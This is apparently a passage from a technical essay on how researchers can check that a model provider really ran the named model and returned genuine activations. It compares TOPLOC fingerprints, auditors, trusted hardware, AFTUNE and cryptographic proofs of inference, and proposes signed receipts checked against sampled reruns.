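Storing every activation for a later check takes a lot of space. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, estimate 6.7 terabytes for the last-layer activations of 100,000 queries to Llama 3.1 70B, at 4,096 tokens each. Their method keeps a much smaller record that a checker can still compare with a rerun:

1. At every 32nd generated token, the provider takes the last hidden state and finds its 128 largest entries by absolute value.
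2. It treats each entry's position as x and its value, read as a 16-bit integer, as y, and computes the polynomial that passes through all 128 points. The polynomial has 128 coefficients of two bytes each.
3. The checker reruns the model, finds the 128 largest entries in its own activation, and evaluates the polynomial at their positions.
4. It compares each result with its own value. In bfloat16, it accepts the record if at most 38 exponents differ and the mantissas of the others differ by at most 10 on average, with a median of at most 8.

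An example with two entries shows why a polynomial works. Suppose the largest entries are 7 at position 1 and 5 at position 4, and all arithmetic is modulo 11, meaning each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 11. The line through both points is y = 3x + 4, since 3 × 1 + 4 = 7 and 3 × 4 + 4 = 16, which leaves a remainder of 5. The provider sends only the coefficients 3 and 4. A checker whose largest entries are at positions 1 and 4 recovers 7 and 5. If another model had its largest entry at position 2, the checker would get 10, which is unrelated to that model's activation. Using remainders avoids rounding errors in the polynomial itself. In the real method, each position is also replaced by its remainder after division by a number chosen to keep all 128 positions distinct, and the provider sends that number too.

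The method relies on large entries because rounding affects them least. In 2,000 queries to Llama 3.1 8B, the exponent matched exactly for 99.5% of the 128 largest entries at the 2,048th generated token, compared with 91.5% of all entries.

A record takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the 262 kB that the complete activations take. Most of the saving comes from skipping 31 of every 32 tokens and keeping only 128 of 4,096 entries. The polynomial makes the record about three times smaller, because it uses two bytes per entry, while storing each position and value separately would take six.

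Ong and colleagues tested the method across two types of GPU, one and two GPUs, and three implementations of attention. At most 28 of the 128 exponents differed between honest runs, while at least 125 differed when a different model was used. The method also detected three hidden system prompts, including a short instruction to praise tacos, which changed at least 67 exponents. It rejected every bfloat16 run that was reported as float32.

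Ong and colleagues report 100% accuracy, but they chose the thresholds after looking at the errors in some of these same experiments. The gap between 28 and 67 is wide enough that the results for models and prompts will probably hold elsewhere. Detection of smaller changes is less certain. The margin between 8-bit and bfloat16 inference was small, and Ong and colleagues expect minor prompt edits and light fine-tuning to be much harder to detect. Karvonen and colleagues write that TOPLOC's single threshold fails to detect quantization, but they did detect 4-bit weights from the same records by training a classifier for each model.

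The main limitation for an SAE user is that TOPLOC covers only the last hidden state, so a valid record doesn't show that a vector labelled "layer 50" came from the same run. The provider could make a second record at the SAE's site, but someone would have to measure new thresholds there. In the middle of a network, a few coordinates can be large on almost every token, which would make different texts look more alike.

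These comparisons also don't show that the model wrote the response. A provider could generate text with a cheaper model, run it through the named one, and return matching activations. This is harmless if the researcher supplied the text, but it would invalidate a study of whether the named model lies. Token-DiFR, the other method in the same paper, checks which model generated the text. The provider and the checker choose tokens using the same random seed, so more than 98% of their choices should agree, and the checker scores how far the provider's other choices are from its own. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens.

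### What outsiders can learn about a closed model

With closed weights, the user can't rerun the model to check the activations. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested what customers can learn from an API's ordinary output when a provider secretly substitutes a cheaper model. Classifiers trained to distinguish the text of four models from that of their 8-bit versions were 48.7% to 51.7% accurate, no better than guessing. Asking a model to identify itself revealed at most its family and developer. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on the MMLU benchmark, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%.

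A statistical test that compares the distributions of two sets of responses did better on larger models, but it did no better than chance when the provider substituted the quantized model on only a fifth of requests. Log-probabilities gave the strongest evidence, but checking them requires a reference copy of the model, and a provider can stop returning them. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software-based method works reliably and universally against a determined adversary.

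That conclusion is too pessimistic for open models whose providers return activations. The study also found that greedy outputs from APIs never exactly matched local ones, but Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the size of the differences instead of requiring equality. The conclusion holds for closed models, where any useful check needs the provider's cooperation.

### Auditors and trusted hardware

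The simplest way for the provider to cooperate is to give an auditor access to the weights. The auditor reruns a random sample of requests and compares the activations with those the researcher received. The researcher should send the received activations, or a hash of them, directly to the auditor, because otherwise the provider could show the auditor different ones.

An auditor can also prepare a check in advance and then run it without the weights. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) train each registered model to favour a secret set of words in its reasoning summaries, and the auditor later counts those words. This detects a change of model family or size, but it certifies only the summary, not the answer or any activation.

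A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a protected part of a processor that keeps the machine's owner from altering what runs inside it. It also produces an attestation, which is a signed statement identifying the code it loaded. If that code checks a hash of the weights and signs the activations it returns, the researcher has to trust the chip maker but not the provider's staff. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on an H100 GPU with and without this protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protection reduced throughput by 2.9% and increased the wait for the first token from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With one request at a time, it reduced throughput by 15%.

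Many large models run on several machines or on chips without a TEE. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes AFTUNE, a system that runs the model on ordinary GPUs and uses a TEE only for checking. The provider divides the layers into blocks, saves the activations at block boundaries, and sends hashes of them to the client. The client chooses a block only after receiving the hashes. The TEE then loads that block's weights, checks them against a published hash, recomputes the block's output from its saved input, and compares the result with the saved output.

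For Llama 3.1 8B, recording added 4–14% to inference time and 0.8–3.8 MB of storage per request, and a check took 6–13 seconds. The scheme suits SAE research because a block boundary is a point in the residual stream. Goodfire trained its dictionary for this model on the output of layer 19, which is a boundary when blocks are four layers long, if Goodfire counted from zero. A researcher who received that activation exactly as saved could hash it and compare the hash with the provider's. Checking the five blocks up to that point would then cover the whole computation behind it. Checking one at random would expose a completely different model, but would catch tampering in a single block only one time in five.

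Jin and colleagues found that rounding errors from honest inference in bfloat16 were so large that a deliberate change big enough to alter the output could pass as rounding error. They therefore treat float32 as the minimum precision for checking inference. The overheads above are probably for bfloat16, the default in their experiments, so they would be higher with float32. They add that a provider serving live requests rarely has time to compute such a change, but a provider returning research data hours later may have enough time.

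### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof removes the need for trusted hardware. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, a short code that binds it to those weights without revealing them, and then proves that a result was computed with them. These proofs are slow to generate. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) found that zkLLM, an established system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama 2 7B.

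One method checks a small part of the run. The provider commits to every activation, which takes 5.8 milliseconds. The client picks a random output value, and the provider reveals the activations and weights that produced it. The client repeats the calculation, then picks one of those activations at random and checks it the same way, continuing back to the input. The proof is about 3.4 MB, compared with 183 kB for zkLLM, and takes 12 milliseconds to check.

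The method is good at catching a provider that honestly runs a clearly different model. It is much weaker against a provider that alters a few numbers, since a single path has only a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through one altered entry in a layer with 4,096 entries. Anchuri and colleagues leave full protection for language models as an open problem. Early activation sites are harder to check, because differences between the base and chat versions of Llama 2 were about 20 times smaller in the first block than in the last. The proofs also reveal some of the model's weights. Judging by its size, each proof could expose several hundred thousand of the 7 billion, which a closed developer is unlikely to accept.

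*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) keeps the weights, hidden prompts and activations secret while the model runs in its normal number format. One proof for Qwen3 0.6B took 450 seconds to generate on a GPU and 10 milliseconds to check. At the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong without being caught. Lowering that limit to a tenth makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which applies sampled proofs to models of up to 70 billion parameters, also notes that the unchecked part of a committed run can be invalid.

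Song's proof covers only the response. To certify an activation as well, the provider would have to reveal it and prove that it came from the committed run.

### What each method certifies

The table assumes each check passes. The last column matters mainly for hosted services, since a user who encodes locally already knows which SAE ran.

| Method | Model | Input | Returned activations | SAE encoding |
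|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal FVU and L0 | No | No | No | Partly |
| Rerun with open weights | Yes, within rounding | Yes | Yes | Only if the checker also reruns the SAE |
| TOPLOC on the last layer | Yes, except small changes | Yes, except small edits | No | No |
| Tests on an API's text | Only large substitutions | No | No | No |
| Auditor with the weights | Yes, for sampled requests | Yes, if the auditor sees all tokens | Yes, if the researcher shares them | Only if the auditor also reruns the SAE |
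| Whole model in a TEE | Yes, if the weights' hash is known | Yes, if the code signs it | Yes, if the code signs them | Yes, if the SAE runs inside too |
| AFTUNE | In the checked blocks | Yes, if the first block is checked | At checked block boundaries | No |
| Anchuri and colleagues' proof | Rules out clearly different models | Yes, along the sampled path | Only the revealed entries | No |
| Song's proof | Yes, up to the error limit | Yes, including a hidden prompt | No | No |

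For closed models, "yes" in the second column means only that the provider used weights that match a published hash or commitment. Someone with access still has to confirm that these are the named model's weights.

The easiest useful step for a research access programme is to have the provider sign a receipt for every reply. The receipt should contain the exact model build, a hash of all the token IDs including any hidden prompt, and a hash of the returned activations. Hashing and signing take very little compute compared with running the model. As Song points out, a receipt is only a statement by the provider, which is the party under suspicion, so someone also needs to rerun a random sample of requests. Any researcher can do this if the weights are open and the provider discloses the token IDs. If the weights are closed, the programme needs one auditor with access to the model, but rerunning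 30 requests of 1,000 tokens each means processing only 30,000 tokens. The provider has to sign before it learns which requests the auditor will choose. If a receipt doesn't match the rerun, the researcher can show the mismatch to others as evidence.
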